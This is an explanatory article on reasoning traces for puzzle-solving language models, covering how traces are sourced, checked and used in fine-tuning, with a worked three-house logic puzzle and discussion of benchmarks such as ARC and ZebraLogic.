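# Natural-language reasoning traces for training and diagnosing models that solve puzzles

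## What is a reasoning trace attached to a puzzle?

A reasoning trace is a written sequence of steps leading from a puzzle to its answer. Most puzzle collections for testing language models contain only puzzles and answers, but a few also include a trace for every puzzle, written in ordinary sentences. Researchers hope that models trained on enough of these traces will get better at working through new puzzles themselves. They also hope to use the traces for diagnosis, by comparing a failed attempt with the trace to find the step where the attempt went wrong.

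### A three-house example

Three houses stand in a row, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right. Ana, Ben and Cy live in them, one to a house. Ben lives immediately to the right of Ana, and Cy does not live in house 3. Who lives where? A trace for this puzzle could run:

1. Ana and Ben fill houses 1 and 2, or houses 2 and 3.
2. So Cy is in house 3 or house 1.
3. The second clue rules out house 3, so Cy is in house 1.
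4. Ana is in house 2 and Ben is in house 3.

Three people can occupy three houses in six ways. The first clue leaves two of the six, and the second clue leaves one.

If those four lines come with the puzzle, they are a reference trace. They may come from a person, a template with blanks for the names, a solver program, or another model. If a model produces its own steps before or beside its answer, those steps are a model-written trace. The two traces can be identical word for word, but researchers use the reference trace as the standard and compare the model-written trace with it.

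### The puzzles

The example is a tiny logic-grid puzzle, also known as a zebra puzzle or Einstein's riddle. Larger puzzles have more houses and more attributes, such as each resident's drink or hobby, so that the clues interlock. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) assembles 1,000 logic-grid puzzles, ranging from two houses with two attributes to six houses with six.

Sudoku is one of many pencil puzzles, in which the solver writes digits, shades cells or draws lines on a grid under fixed rules. In slitherlink, the lines must form a single closed loop. Some pencil puzzles can be solved by routine methods, but others need a clever idea. *Sudoku-Bench* (2025) includes 100 hand-made Sudokus from the Japanese publisher Nikoli whose solution paths are meant to bring out human-like reasoning.

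The answer to a maze is a path from the start to the exit. The trace can be either the list of moves along that path or a record of the whole search, including dead ends.

ARC tasks have no written clues. They come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI, which François Chollet introduced in 2019. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format. The solver sees typically two to five pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be that objects fall to the bottom. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, which can be as large as 30 by 30 cells in ten colours.

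Puzzlehunts, such as the annual MIT Mystery Hunt, are team competitions whose puzzles are very different from Sudoku. A team may receive a page of odd pictures with no instructions, and must work out what to do with them before extracting the answer, a word or phrase.

### Why researchers use puzzles

A logic-grid puzzle has one solution, which a program can check instantly, whereas people can argue at length about whether an essay or a medical opinion is right. Researchers can also generate these puzzles as needed. Lin and colleagues' program fills a grid at random to create the solution and lists the clues that are true of it. It then removes clues one at a time, using a solver to confirm that only one solution remains, and stops when removing any other clue would allow more than one.

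The same program sets the difficulty. A puzzle with N houses and M attributes has (N!)^M possible arrangements before the clues rule any out. The three-house example, with one attribute, has 6, while a puzzle with six houses and six attributes has about 1.4 × 10^17. Size is a rough guide to difficulty because a big puzzle with informative clues can be easy, so Lin and colleagues also count how often a standard solver program runs into a contradiction and has to back up. Grading the puzzles shows differences in performance that an average hides. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, a large model of its day, solved 32.6% of the puzzles overall, but 22.5% of the medium ones, 1.5% of the large ones and none of the largest. Newer models have long overtaken those scores, but the decline is still useful evidence because a model that had fully mastered a general procedure would not be expected to fall off so steeply.

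Puzzles are especially attractive for reasoning traces because a program can often check individual steps. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) recommends logic-grid puzzles partly for their clean symbolic form, which lets a program turn each clue into a formula. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) collects 62,231 pencil puzzles of 94 varieties and includes software that checks the board after every move and identifies any rule violation, such as two shaded cells touching. The puzzles come from an online community that considers it bad manners to post solutions, so a model is unlikely to have memorised them.

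A move can be unjustified even if it breaks no rule. Suppose a solver of the three-house puzzle begins by writing "Ana is in house 1". No clue forbids this, and the problem appears only when Ben takes house 2, leaving Cy only house 3. A checker that looks for broken rules will accept the first move, and one that compares moves with the solution will reject it, but neither tests whether the move follows from what came before. A puzzlehunt may have no step checker at all, because the hard step is realising, for example, that the pictures are all anagrams.

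### Some terms

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights of a model already trained on a large body of general text by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For the three-house puzzle, the target in answer-only training is "Cy 1, Ana 2, Ben 3", while the target in trace training also includes the four steps.

Exact match scoring counts an answer as right only if all of it is right. ARC uses exact match. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) notes that a solver has two attempts and earns no partial credit, so one wrong cell in a grid of hundreds fails the whole task. Exact match discards information about how an answer is wrong. In the three-house puzzle, the order Ana, Ben, Cy satisfies the first clue but not the second, and puts nobody in the right house. The order Cy, Ben, Ana puts Cy in the right house and swaps the other two. Both score zero.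 A count of correct cells would rank the second answer higher, but it would not show that the two mistakes are of different kinds.

A task family is a set of puzzles that share one hidden rule and differ in details such as colour, size and position. *ARC-TGI* (Lehmann, Khushbakht and colleagues, 2026) centres on task families and presents programs that turn a single ARC task into endless variants, each with a matching trace. For the three-house puzzle, the simplest family would keep the clues and change the names.

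An out-of-distribution test uses puzzles that differ in a stated way from those used in training. For example, the test puzzles might have five houses where the training puzzles had three, or include a clue type that never appeared in training, such as "two houses stand between Ana and Ben". Stating the difference matters because a report that a model "solves new puzzles" means little unless readers know how new the puzzles were. Chollet and his co-workers designed ARC so that every task has its own rule and nobody can prepare for any of them in advance. By that standard, a puzzle that applies a familiar rule to different colours is hardly new.

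### Right, valid and faithful

Even in the three-house puzzle, a model can give a right answer, a valid trace or a faithful trace without giving all three. People often confuse these properties.

You can't learn much from a right answer about how the solver reached it. For example, Chollet and colleagues later found that the entries in the first ARC contest, in 2020, had together solved 49% of the hidden tasks, mostly by brute-force program search. This method tries huge numbers of small programs until one fits the example grids, which does not resemble a person's line of thought.

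In a valid trace, the puzzle's rules allow every step, and every step follows from what came before. For example, a model might write, "Cy is not in house 3, so Cy is in house 1. That leaves Ana in 2 and Ben in 3." The answer is correct, but the first inference is invalid because the second clue alone doesn't rule out house 2. A model can also work through all four steps correctly and then copy the wrong name into its final answer.

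A faithful trace reflects what actually produced the model's answer. A model that remembers this puzzle's solution from training could still write the same four sound steps as a model that used them to reach the answer. Researchers therefore can't tell whether a trace is faithful just by reading it; they have to change the model or its text and see what happens to the answer. A crude trace can also be faithful. For example, "I guessed" is a poor argument for Cy being in house 1, but it may accurately describe how the model got that answer.

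### From rationales to reasoning models

Training on written reasoning predates the current chatbots. Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017), in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, collected about 100,000 algebra questions with plain-language explanations and trained a model to generate the explanation along with the answer. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, fine-tuned models to write intermediate results onto a "scratchpad" before answering, which helped with long addition and with predicting what a computer program will do. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, showed that large models would write out steps without fine-tuning if the prompt contained a few worked examples, and that they then solved more problems. Since late 2024, AI companies have sold "reasoning models" that write long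 traces by default. In Waugh's tests of March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 0.33% of 300 pencil puzzles with its reasoning switched off and 27% with it set to maximum.

The best models now solve nearly all ARC tasks. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the original ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 in an entry dated November 17, 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 are within about two points of it on both. Contest entries, which have to run offline, have improved just as steeply. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 winner scored 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), written after the results came out on December 4, reports that the 2026 winner scored 91.25%.

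The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the static grids with small games whose rules and goals the player must discover. GPT-6.2 scores 100% on it in a more generous test setup. In the standard setup, by Faisal's account, it scores 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%. An earlier post, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, explains the difference. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The more generous setup also preserves its reasoning state between requests, in a form that outsiders cannot read.

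Researchers cannot tell from high scores like these what reference traces contribute, because a company's model has been through many kinds of training. To isolate the effect, they need models they can fine-tune themselves, with and without traces, and those are mostly smaller. Smaller models still have plenty of room to improve. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, for example, had a score of 42.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in August 2026.

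### Two uses and a dispute

Lehmann and colleagues propose using traces as supervision or as diagnostics when models fail. The two wrong answers above illustrate the diagnostic use. Ana, Ben, Cy is consistent with the reference trace through step 2 but departs from it at step 3, where the second clue comes in. Cy, Ben, Ana is consistent with the trace until step 4, which suggests that the model confused left with right. A weakness of this method is that a puzzle usually has more than one valid route to its solution. A solver could begin with Cy, who must be in house 1 or 2, notice that house 2 would separate Ana from Ben, and conclude that Cy is in house 1. This argument is valid but barely matches the reference trace.

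People disagree about what a model learns from training on traces. The optimistic view is that a trace breaks one hard inference into several easy ones, and a model that has seen thousands of traces may learn the procedure they share, which is to place the linked pair, see which houses are left, and cross off what the other clues forbid. Sceptics point out that fine-tuning rewards predicting the next word of the trace, and most of those words are boilerplate. A model can become very good at predicting "so Cy is in house" while remaining poor at predicting the number that comes next, which is the only part that requires reasoning. On this view, the model has learned the style of the traces rather than the procedure. A third possibility is that the additional words help because they give the model more computation before it answers, regardless of their content.

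Experiments can partly distinguish these accounts because they predict different results. If a model has learned the procedure from puzzles with three houses, it should also solve puzzles with five, and shuffling the training traces so that each accompanies the wrong puzzle should make it perform worse. If it has learned a style, shuffling should do little harm, and the model should write fluent explanations for five-house puzzles that put people in the wrong houses. A model could also learn a procedure that works for three houses but stops working somewhere before five.

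## Where do the traces come from, and how are they checked?

To test whether models learn the procedure in their training traces, a researcher first needs traces that contain a sound procedure. Some traces lack one, and their faults depend on their source. The four main sources are people, templates, solver programs and language models.

### Written by people

The simplest way to get a trace is to ask someone who has solved the puzzle to explain it. However, people tend to leave out whatever seems obvious to them, and they rarely notice. *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines* (Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues, 2021) addressed this in its LARC collection by making explanation a two-player game.

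One player, the describer, works out the rule of an ARC task from its example grids, then writes what to expect in the input grid, how large the output grid is, and how to produce the output. The other player, the builder, receives this description and a new input grid, but not the examples, and has to draw the right output. Before any builder sees a description, the describer has to solve the task with it, and the researchers discard it if the describer fails.

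Describers passed this test about 75% of the time, and builders drew the right grid about half the time. Of the 400 tasks, 354 had at least one description that led a builder to the right grid. The collection cost $3,667, or roughly $10 for each of those tasks. Acquaviva and colleagues kept the cost down with an algorithm that decided which tasks each of the 323 participants would describe and which descriptions they would test. They estimated that simply collecting 20 annotations for every task would have cost at least $10,800.

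A single success is weak evidence that a description is complete. An instruction like "move the blocks to the side" passes if the builder happens to choose the correct side. The describer has also found the rule before starting to write, so the description covers how to carry out the rule but leaves out the false starts and the moment of insight involved in discovering it.

Human explanations also contain more than steps. Acquaviva and colleagues labelled 532 phrases from successful descriptions and found three kinds in roughly equal numbers: instructions a reader could carry out, remarks about which ideas matter, and checks on the result. The remarks and checks help a human reader, but anyone comparing a model's steps with a human trace must first separate out the instructions.

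Puzzlehunt organisers already publish explanations of their puzzles. *PuzzleWorld* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 667 puzzles from Puzzled Pint, a monthly event. The official solutions are images that text-recognition software often misreads, so people transcribed them as sequences of steps. A step usually begins with an operation, such as spotting a pattern, then gives its result, sometimes with a figure. In one puzzle, the solver answers each clue with a word, places the words in a circular diagram, reads around the circle and picks out the letters of ROLL WITH IT. Traces average 5.4 steps of 22.5 words each, and a few hard puzzles need up to 30 steps.

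OpenAI's GPT-4o then screened the traces for ambiguous steps and gaps in logic, and flagged 12.11% of them, or about 81 puzzles. Two people reviewed the flagged traces and corrected 10.93% of the collection, or about 73, so most of the flags were justified. To look for errors GPT-4o had missed, people also checked a random 5% of the dataset and judged 96.5% of that sample correct. The sample was only about 33 puzzles, so the estimate is rough. If it holds for the whole collection, about 23 traces still contain a mistake.

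Li and colleagues use these traces both to score models and to fine-tune one. The puzzle's designers wrote the solutions already knowing the answers, which matters for both uses. A team might spend ten minutes trying anagrams before anyone thinks of the circular diagram, but the official solution goes straight to it.

### Filled in from templates

A template lets one person's explanation be reused across thousands of puzzles. Lehmann and colleagues released ARC-TGI, a set of 461 short Python programs called generators, one for each task family. A generator samples input grids, applies the family's fixed rule to get the outputs, and assembles the pairs into a puzzle. Its author also writes two templates, each a chain of sentences with slots, to describe the input grid and the transformation. The program fills the slots with the values it sampled, such as colours, sizes or positions.

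Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, illustrate the method with a family in which coloured horizontal segments lie scattered across a grid and the solver has to gather them into a neat stack. In the original ARC task, the stack sits at the bottom and lines up on the right. The generator can also put it at the top or line it up on the left. A template for this family could read:

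- Input: The grid contains several separate horizontal segments, each in one colour.
- Transformation: Gather the segments into a single stack at the {top/bottom} of the grid. Line up their {left/right} ends.

The program leaves the input sentence as it is and fills the slots in the transformation. Two puzzles from the family could therefore come with these versions:

- Gather the segments into a single stack at the bottom of the grid. Line up their right ends.
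- Gather the segments into a single stack at the top of the grid. Line up their left ends.

The slots hold only values that stay the same throughout a puzzle. The number, length and colours of the segments change from grid to grid, so they cannot appear in the sentences. The trace therefore gives the rule but not the steps for applying it to the test grid. A model that has learned to write "line up their right ends" still has to work out which cells that means.

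A generator rejects any draw of grids that leaves the rule ambiguous. In one family, for example, the rule treats 3×3 objects differently from 5×5 objects, so the generator makes sure that the examples include at least one of each. The software also enforces restrictions that a family declares, such as no new colours in the test grid. Not every family needs this restriction. In a tiny sample task from ARC Prize, a single coloured cell fills a 2×2 grid with its colour, and people can still solve the test even though its colour appears in none of the examples.

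Finally, every puzzle comes with a program that has the sampled values written into it. Running this program on the input grids must reproduce every stored output exactly. If whoever wrote the generator misunderstood the ARC task, the puzzle will still pass this check, because the program contains the same rule that produced the outputs. Nishat and colleagues therefore warn that a generator is valid only if it encodes the intended rule and allows no unintended shortcuts.

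Running the program does not test the sentences. Suppose an author typed "right" into the template above where there should have been a slot. The program would still reproduce every grid, but the trace would be false for every puzzle with a left-aligned stack. Only a reader can catch this kind of error. The ARC-TGI contributors spent 14 months sampling puzzles, reading the traces alongside the grids, and revising whatever was wrong. They would soon notice a misplaced "right", because if both alignments are equally common, the chance that ten sampled puzzles would all be right-aligned is 1 in 1,024. But they could easily miss a sentence that is false for only one puzzle in a thousand.

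Most of the work comes before the first puzzle is generated. Language models drafted much of the generator code and got it working at the first attempt in 40% of cases, rising to 65% after more prompting. People had to write some of the code for the rest. Once a generator works, further puzzles take almost no effort, and Lehmann and colleagues generated 23,050 for their own analysis. But all the traces in a family use nearly the same sentences. A model could therefore do what the sceptics expect: memorise the templates, learn which one fits a puzzle, and write a flawless explanation without being able to produce the grid.

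### Printed by a solver program

Every puzzle in Waugh's Pencil Puzzle Bench has a software-generated, step-by-step solution. A SAT solver, which searches for a way to satisfy a set of logical constraints, finds the completed board and confirms that no other solution exists. Other software then converts the board into a list of moves, such as a left click on column 3, row 5. The list separates the moves needed to complete the puzzle from hints that don't change the solution. The median puzzle takes 78 moves.

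These moves are correct by construction because the software derives them from the solution, but for the same reason they contain no reasoning. The SAT solver outputs a finished board without any record of how it found the solution, and the moves could be listed in many other orders. The equivalent for the three-house puzzle would be "Ana 2, Ben 3, Cy 1". Each placement is right, but the list is not a valid trace because nothing justifies putting Ana in house 2 at the start. Training a model on such a list is close to training it on the answer alone, since the list is the answer split into steps.

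The length of a move list is also a poor guide to how much reasoning a puzzle needs, because long but repetitive solutions are often easy. Waugh found that the number of moves explained 9.2% of the variation in difficulty, while a measure of the solution's compressibility explained 38.5%.

A solver can print the steps of its search instead. For the three-house puzzle, it might try Ana in house 1, which puts Ben in house 2 and Cy in house 3. That breaks the second clue, so the solver backs up and tries Ana in house 2. Every line is justified, and the program can print as many such traces as needed. But a person would more likely start with the linked pair or with Cy than work through the names alphabetically. On a large puzzle, a blind search can also produce pages of dead ends.

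Lee, Liaw and Yogatama (2025), in *FOL-TRACES*, produced traces in which each line does follow from the one before, using logical formulas rather than puzzles. Their program builds a random formula by choosing among "and", "or", "not" and "implies" and nesting the pieces to a set depth. It then simplifies the formula with SymPy, a package for symbolic mathematics, and records each stage. A short chain could run:

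1. not (sunny or (breezy and not breezy))
2. not (sunny or false)
3. not sunny

"Breezy and not breezy" can never be true, so it becomes "false" in the second line. "Sunny or false" is the same as "sunny", which gives the third line. Lee and colleagues measure a formula's size by counting its basic statements and operators, so the formula here shrinks from 7 to 4 to 2.

The training set contains 7.4 million examples, and SymPy verifies the simplification steps. For these random formulas, a language model only replaces abstract letters with words such as "sunny". The logic holds whatever the words mean, so verification doesn't establish whether anyone would want to say the resulting sentence. The program also simplifies a large formula part by part, though a person might begin elsewhere, and it can stop early if the next simplification is too large a jump.

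Lee and colleagues left out the ambiguity of ordinary language to isolate logical inference. This makes their method hard to extend to puzzlehunts, where ambiguity is most of the puzzle, because a solver needs someone to write down the rules first.

### Sampled from a model

Many puzzles have answers but no explanation, template or solver. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, showed that a model can write its own training traces from a set of questions and answers and a few worked examples, typically about ten. They used GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. Their loop has four steps:

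1. Put the worked examples in the prompt and have the model write a trace and an answer for each training question.
2. Keep every trace that ends in the right answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, add the right answer to the prompt as a hint and ask for another trace. Keep the trace if it reaches that answer, but delete the hint from the stored question.
4. Fine-tune the original model on all the traces kept, use the new model to write the next batch, and repeat until its performance levels off.

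Without the hint, the loop eventually stalls because the model learns nothing from questions it cannot solve. In tests on addition, a model trained without hints mostly had to master sums of one length before it made progress on the next. A model trained with hints improved from under 1% to 32% accuracy on two-digit sums after one round of fine-tuning.

The hint also makes bad reasoning more likely to pass the filter. A model given the hint that Cy lives in house 1 can conclude this from the second clue alone, even though that clue doesn't prove it. The trace still passes because its final answer is correct. Since the training example no longer contains the hint, the model then learns to draw such conclusions as if the clues supported them.

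Lucky guesses let more bad traces through the filter. Zelikman and colleagues also used commonsense questions with five options, where a guess is right 20% of the time. Suppose a model reasons soundly about 50 of 100 questions and guesses on the other 50. The filter keeps 50 good traces and about 10 lucky ones, so about one in six kept traces is bad. Among the traces with correct answers, the researchers found circular arguments in which the model restated what the question required, asserted that its chosen option met the requirement, and concluded that the option was correct.

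Sampling more randomly to collect more correct answers also let in more bad reasoning, and the model's written working for addition problems gradually became nonsense.

Most puzzles are harder to solve by luck than multiple-choice questions. A random guess solves the three-house puzzle one time in six but almost never solves a large logic grid. In ordinary addition, too, a mistake in the working nearly always led to a wrong answer, so the filter removed most of the flawed traces. The filter works best when the model needs every step to reach the answer. Even on a large logic grid, a flawed trace can pass if two errors cancel out, if the model has memorized the solution, or if the trace skips the difficult inference and states the result.

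The filter also favours easy questions, so the questions for which the model most needs a trace are the least likely to get one. With hints included, the loop produced usable traces for 86.7% of the commonsense training questions but only 28.7% of a set of school mathematics problems, of which hints contributed just half a percentage point. The model also needs some initial ability. GPT-2, an older and weaker model, could not get the loop started even on arithmetic.

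Model-written traces can still read well. When Zelikman and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rank explanations of correctly answered questions, the workers were 74% more likely to prefer the STaR trace to one written by a person. The researchers took this as a sign of how hard it is to get good explanations from people, not as evidence that their model explains things as well as people can. The failed descriptions in LARC illustrate the same difficulty.

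*EpiCaR* (2026) uses STaR as its main iterative baseline and notes that STaR often harms calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A filter that rewards right answers does not train a model to express doubt.

### The four sources compared

The source of the traces depends largely on whether anyone can write the puzzle's rules as a program. If no one can, as with most puzzlehunts, researchers must either pay people to write the traces or trust a model to generate them.

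| Source | Cost | Validity | Naturalness | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | High for every puzzle | Readers catch many errors, but vague or faulty steps remain | High, with remarks and checks mixed in | Hundreds of puzzles in the collections above |
| Templates | High for each task family, then almost nothing per puzzle | Programs check the grids, and people check a sample of the sentences | Good, but repetitive within a family | Endless variants of 461 families |
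| Solver programs | Low once a solver exists | Correct by construction, though a list of moves gives no reasons | Low, often in an order no person would choose | Tens of thousands of puzzles, or millions of logic formulas |
| Models, filtered by answer | Low per trace, but the model must already have some ability | The filter checks only the answer | High, even when the reasoning is bad | Thousands or more, with hard questions under-represented |

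## How is a model trained on traces?

Trace training works like any other fine-tuning of a language model. Each training text contains a puzzle, its reference trace and the answer, in that order. Given the start of this text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the correct token more probable.

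### The objective

Call the puzzle x, the trace z and the answer y. Training tries to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

loss = −Σ log p(zₜ | x, z₁ … zₜ₋₁) − w × Σ log p(yₜ | x, z, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The first sum runs over the tokens of the trace, where p is the probability the model assigned to each token, given the puzzle and the correct trace up to that point. The second sum does the same for the tokens of the answer, given the puzzle, the whole trace and the answer so far. The weight w sets how much the answer counts. *Native Reasoning Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard version, in which every token counts equally, so w is 1.

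If the model gives the correct token a probability of 1, that token adds nothing to the loss. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Suppose the three-house trace has reached "so Cy is in house", and the model gives "1" and "2" a probability of 0.5 each. The correct token, "1", adds 0.69. The words "is in house" add almost nothing once the model has learned the style.

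Neither sum includes the puzzle's tokens, because the model is given the puzzle and doesn't have to generate it. Developers choose which tokens to score, so they can train models in different ways on the same dataset. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions of a language model, fine-tuned from the same starting point on the same mix of data. For the "thinking" version, the developers scored the final reply together with its trace and left out conversations that had no trace. For the other version, they deleted the traces and scored only the replies.

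The objective rewards imitating one text, even when a puzzle has several valid solutions. Suppose the reference trace for the three-house puzzle starts with the linked pair. A model that gives half its probability to starting with Cy, which is also valid, is penalized as much as one that gives half to a mistake. Wang, Liu and colleagues avoid this by having the model write its own traces instead of using reference traces, and reinforcing those that make the correct answer more probable.

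### How much the answer counts

A trace is usually much longer than its answer. If a 200-token trace and a 10-token answer have equal weights and the same average loss per token, the answer accounts for only about 5% of the total loss. Each answer token would need 20 times the weight of a trace token for the answer to account for half. The imbalance can be far greater. *Balanced Thinking* (Perek, Wiesel and colleagues, 2026) cites a collection of questions about images with traces 150 times as long as the answers. *DICE* (2025) gives a ratio of 135 to 1 for a set of mathematics problems.

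When most of the loss comes from the trace, the total can fall while the answers get worse. Suppose that during training the average loss per token of a 200-token trace drops from 0.5 to 0.3, while the probability of the complete correct answer drops from 50% to 25%. The trace's part of the loss falls from 100 to 60, and the answer's part rises from 0.7 to 1.4. The total falls by 39%, although the model is half as likely to give the right answer.

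Equal average loss is a simplification, because a few tokens account for most of the loss. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) examines the 10% of trace tokens with the highest loss. In traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, common ones include "Perhaps" and "Another", words that introduce a new approach. This complicates the sceptics' argument that most of a trace is easy boilerplate. Boilerplate contributes little to the loss once the model has learned it, but some of the remaining loss comes from the choice between equally good ways to continue rather than from the house number needed to solve the puzzle.

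Perek and colleagues tried to correct the imbalance between trace and answer. One of their conventionally trained models had correctly counted two gas planets among eight, then written that 4/8 is 50% and concluded that half the planets are mainly gas. The researchers averaged the loss separately over the trace and the answer before adding the two, so that length no longer mattered, and gradually halved the trace's weight. Accuracy rose in all six combinations of model and test, by between 0.15 and 2.4 percentage points. Part of this gain may come from models completing more of their responses. For the model that gained 2.4 points, the share of responses without a properly marked answer fell from 4.8% to 2.8%. When the researchers corrected for length but left the weights fixed, the one model they tested gained less than 0.2 points.

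These gains are small for such a large change in emphasis, probably because the answer is easy once the trace is complete. In the three-house puzzle, "Cy 1, Ana 2, Ben 3" only repeats what steps 3 and 4 have established, so extra weight on the answer mostly trains the model to copy. The difficult inference is in a few tokens of the trace. In *VCORE*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead adjusted the weights of individual tokens within the trace, and found especially clear gains for less capable models.

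### Correct steps in training, its own steps in use

During training, the model predicts each token from the correct tokens before it, even where its own prediction would have been wrong. This is called teacher forcing. It is efficient because a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can process the whole text at once. When the model works on a new puzzle, it has no reference trace, so each token depends on what it has already written.

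Suppose the model writes "so Cy is in house 2" at step 3. Ana and Ben have to be next-door neighbours, but only houses 1 and 3 are left, and they aren't next to each other. A model trained only on traces that go straight to the solution has had no practice in recovering from such a mistake. Researchers call this gap between training and use exposure bias, and *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) describes attempts to close it going back to 2011. The search records that some solver programs print include dead ends, which is one advantage they have over tidier traces.

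Small error rates per step compound over a long trace. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time when the earlier steps are correct, and never recovers from a mistake, it would complete a 4-step trace correctly 96% of the time and a 30-step trace, the length of the longest in PuzzleWorld, 74% of the time. At 95% per step, those figures drop to 81% and 21%.

*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) proved that the damage has a limit. When the model writes its own steps, its error rate on the final answer cannot exceed the sum of the error rates on all its predictions, including the answer, measured with correct earlier steps. This is because a model that would get every step right under teacher forcing will write those same steps unaided. Thirty predictions with a 1% error rate each can therefore produce at most 30% wrong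 answers. With a 5% error rate each, the sum is 150%, so the result sets no useful limit.

How far a mistake spreads also depends on the task. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, use the example of 7 × 26, which a model can work out as follows:

1. 7 × 2 = 14
2. 10 × 14 = 140
3. 7 × 6 = 42
4. 140 + 42 = 182

If the model writes 15 in the first line and makes no other mistake, the result is 192, which is 10 too high. If it instead writes 43 in the third line, the result is only 1 too high. Zhang and colleagues separate the error a model would make on the last question even if the earlier steps were correct from the error it adds by relying on its own earlier steps. They prove that in the worst case the added error can stay bounded, grow in proportion to the number of steps, or grow exponentially, depending on how strongly each step magnifies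 earlier discrepancies. The proof requires that a small change in one step has a limited effect on the next. Logic puzzles often break this condition, since moving Cy by one house can make the rest of the puzzle impossible. Zhang and colleagues show that when the condition fails, a model can be very nearly right on every question and still end up with the largest possible error.

One remedy is to train the model on traces it has started itself. In on-policy distillation, a small "student" model writes a trace and a stronger "teacher" model supplies a probability for each token. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, found that flawed student traces are unfamiliar text for the teacher, which tends to give the student's tokens low probabilities without offering useful guidance on how to continue. In their method, the student writes until the teacher finds a step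 too improbable, and the teacher then continues from the last sound step. The training text keeps the student's mistake and adds the correction after it, so the model gets examples of recovering from mistakes. The average improvement was about 3%.

### Four ways to arrange trace and answer

The objective above puts the trace before the answer. Researchers have also used other arrangements, which differ in what the model is trained to do and in whether its trace can influence its answer.

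| Arrangement | What the model learns to predict | Can its own trace influence its answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Trace before answer | The trace from the puzzle, then the answer from both | Yes |
| Answer before trace | The answer from the puzzle, then the trace from both | No |
| Separate tasks | The answer from the puzzle and, as another exercise, the trace from the puzzle | No |
| Trace as input | The answer from the puzzle and a trace that someone else supplies | It does not write one |

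Only a model that writes the trace before the answer can learn to work out a intermediate step in writing and then build on it. However, errors in the trace carry over into the answer. *Distilling Reasoning Ability from Large Language Models with Adaptive Thinking* (2024) argues that because a trace typically contains the answer, the model comes to depend on the trace more than on the question. A minor error or even an irrelevant remark can then make the answer wrong, and small models make errors more often.

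Putting the answer first removes that risk, and a user who wants only the answer can stop the model before it explains. But the model has to produce the answer without written working. The trace can still help during training, because learning to explain why Cy is in house 1 may change the same weights that the model uses to place Cy. In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (2024), the small model Phi-1.5 scored between 1.4 and 9 points higher on three sets of multiple-choice questions when the trace came after the answer. That result may not hold for a large logic grid, where each placement depends on several others and the model has more to work out before it can answer.

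Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, trained a model to write the trace and the answer as separate tasks. A prefix on each question indicated which one to write, and the researchers requested only the answer when they used the trained model. Both tasks share the model's weights, so training on one can improve the other, but the trace and the answer can still disagree. For example, the model could put Cy in house 1 in its trace and in house 2 in its answer. *SCOTT* (2023) rejects both this method and answer-first training because the trace plays no part in the model's decision and so cannot be assumed to be faithful.

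Supplying the trace as input removes the first sum from the objective. The model can learn to extract the answer from a trace, but it isn't trained to write one, and new puzzles come without traces. For the three-house puzzle, it would only have to copy the placements from steps 3 and 4. The same problem affects testing. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that scoring answers with the correct trace already in place tests only the last step.

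### Why written steps can extend what a model can do

A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can do many computations in parallel, but when each step of a calculation depends on the one before, the number of layers limits how many steps the model can do in one pass. Writing a step down gets around this limit because the result becomes part of the input, so the model can use it from the first layer when it computes the next token.

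Li, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on four test problems, one of which was composing permutations. This is like solving a puzzle that lists a series of moves by five neighbours, each a complete reshuffling of their five houses, and asks who ends up where. A person would update the list of residents after every move. Without written steps, the models' accuracy mostly stayed at about 20%, the same as guessing one of five. With the intermediate arrangements written out, they could solve the problem.

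Li, Liu and colleagues also tested whether a model might benefit from the extra information in a trace without needing to write anything. They trained further models to predict the intermediate results as additional labels, without ever feeding those results back as input. These models always did better than models trained on answers alone. But on the three problems believed to require long serial calculations, including the reshuffling one, writing the steps out worked better still, especially in models with few layers.

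Mathematical results support the same explanation. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved that a transformer with a limited number of layers cannot directly answer certain arithmetic and equation problems unless its size grows enormously with the length of the problem. A transformer of constant size can solve them if it writes out the derivation. Some proofs that transformers fail without written steps assume widely believed but unproved conjectures about which problems are hard to solve in parallel. Li, Liu and colleagues proved such a limit without these conjectures for transformers that round every number to a fixed precision.

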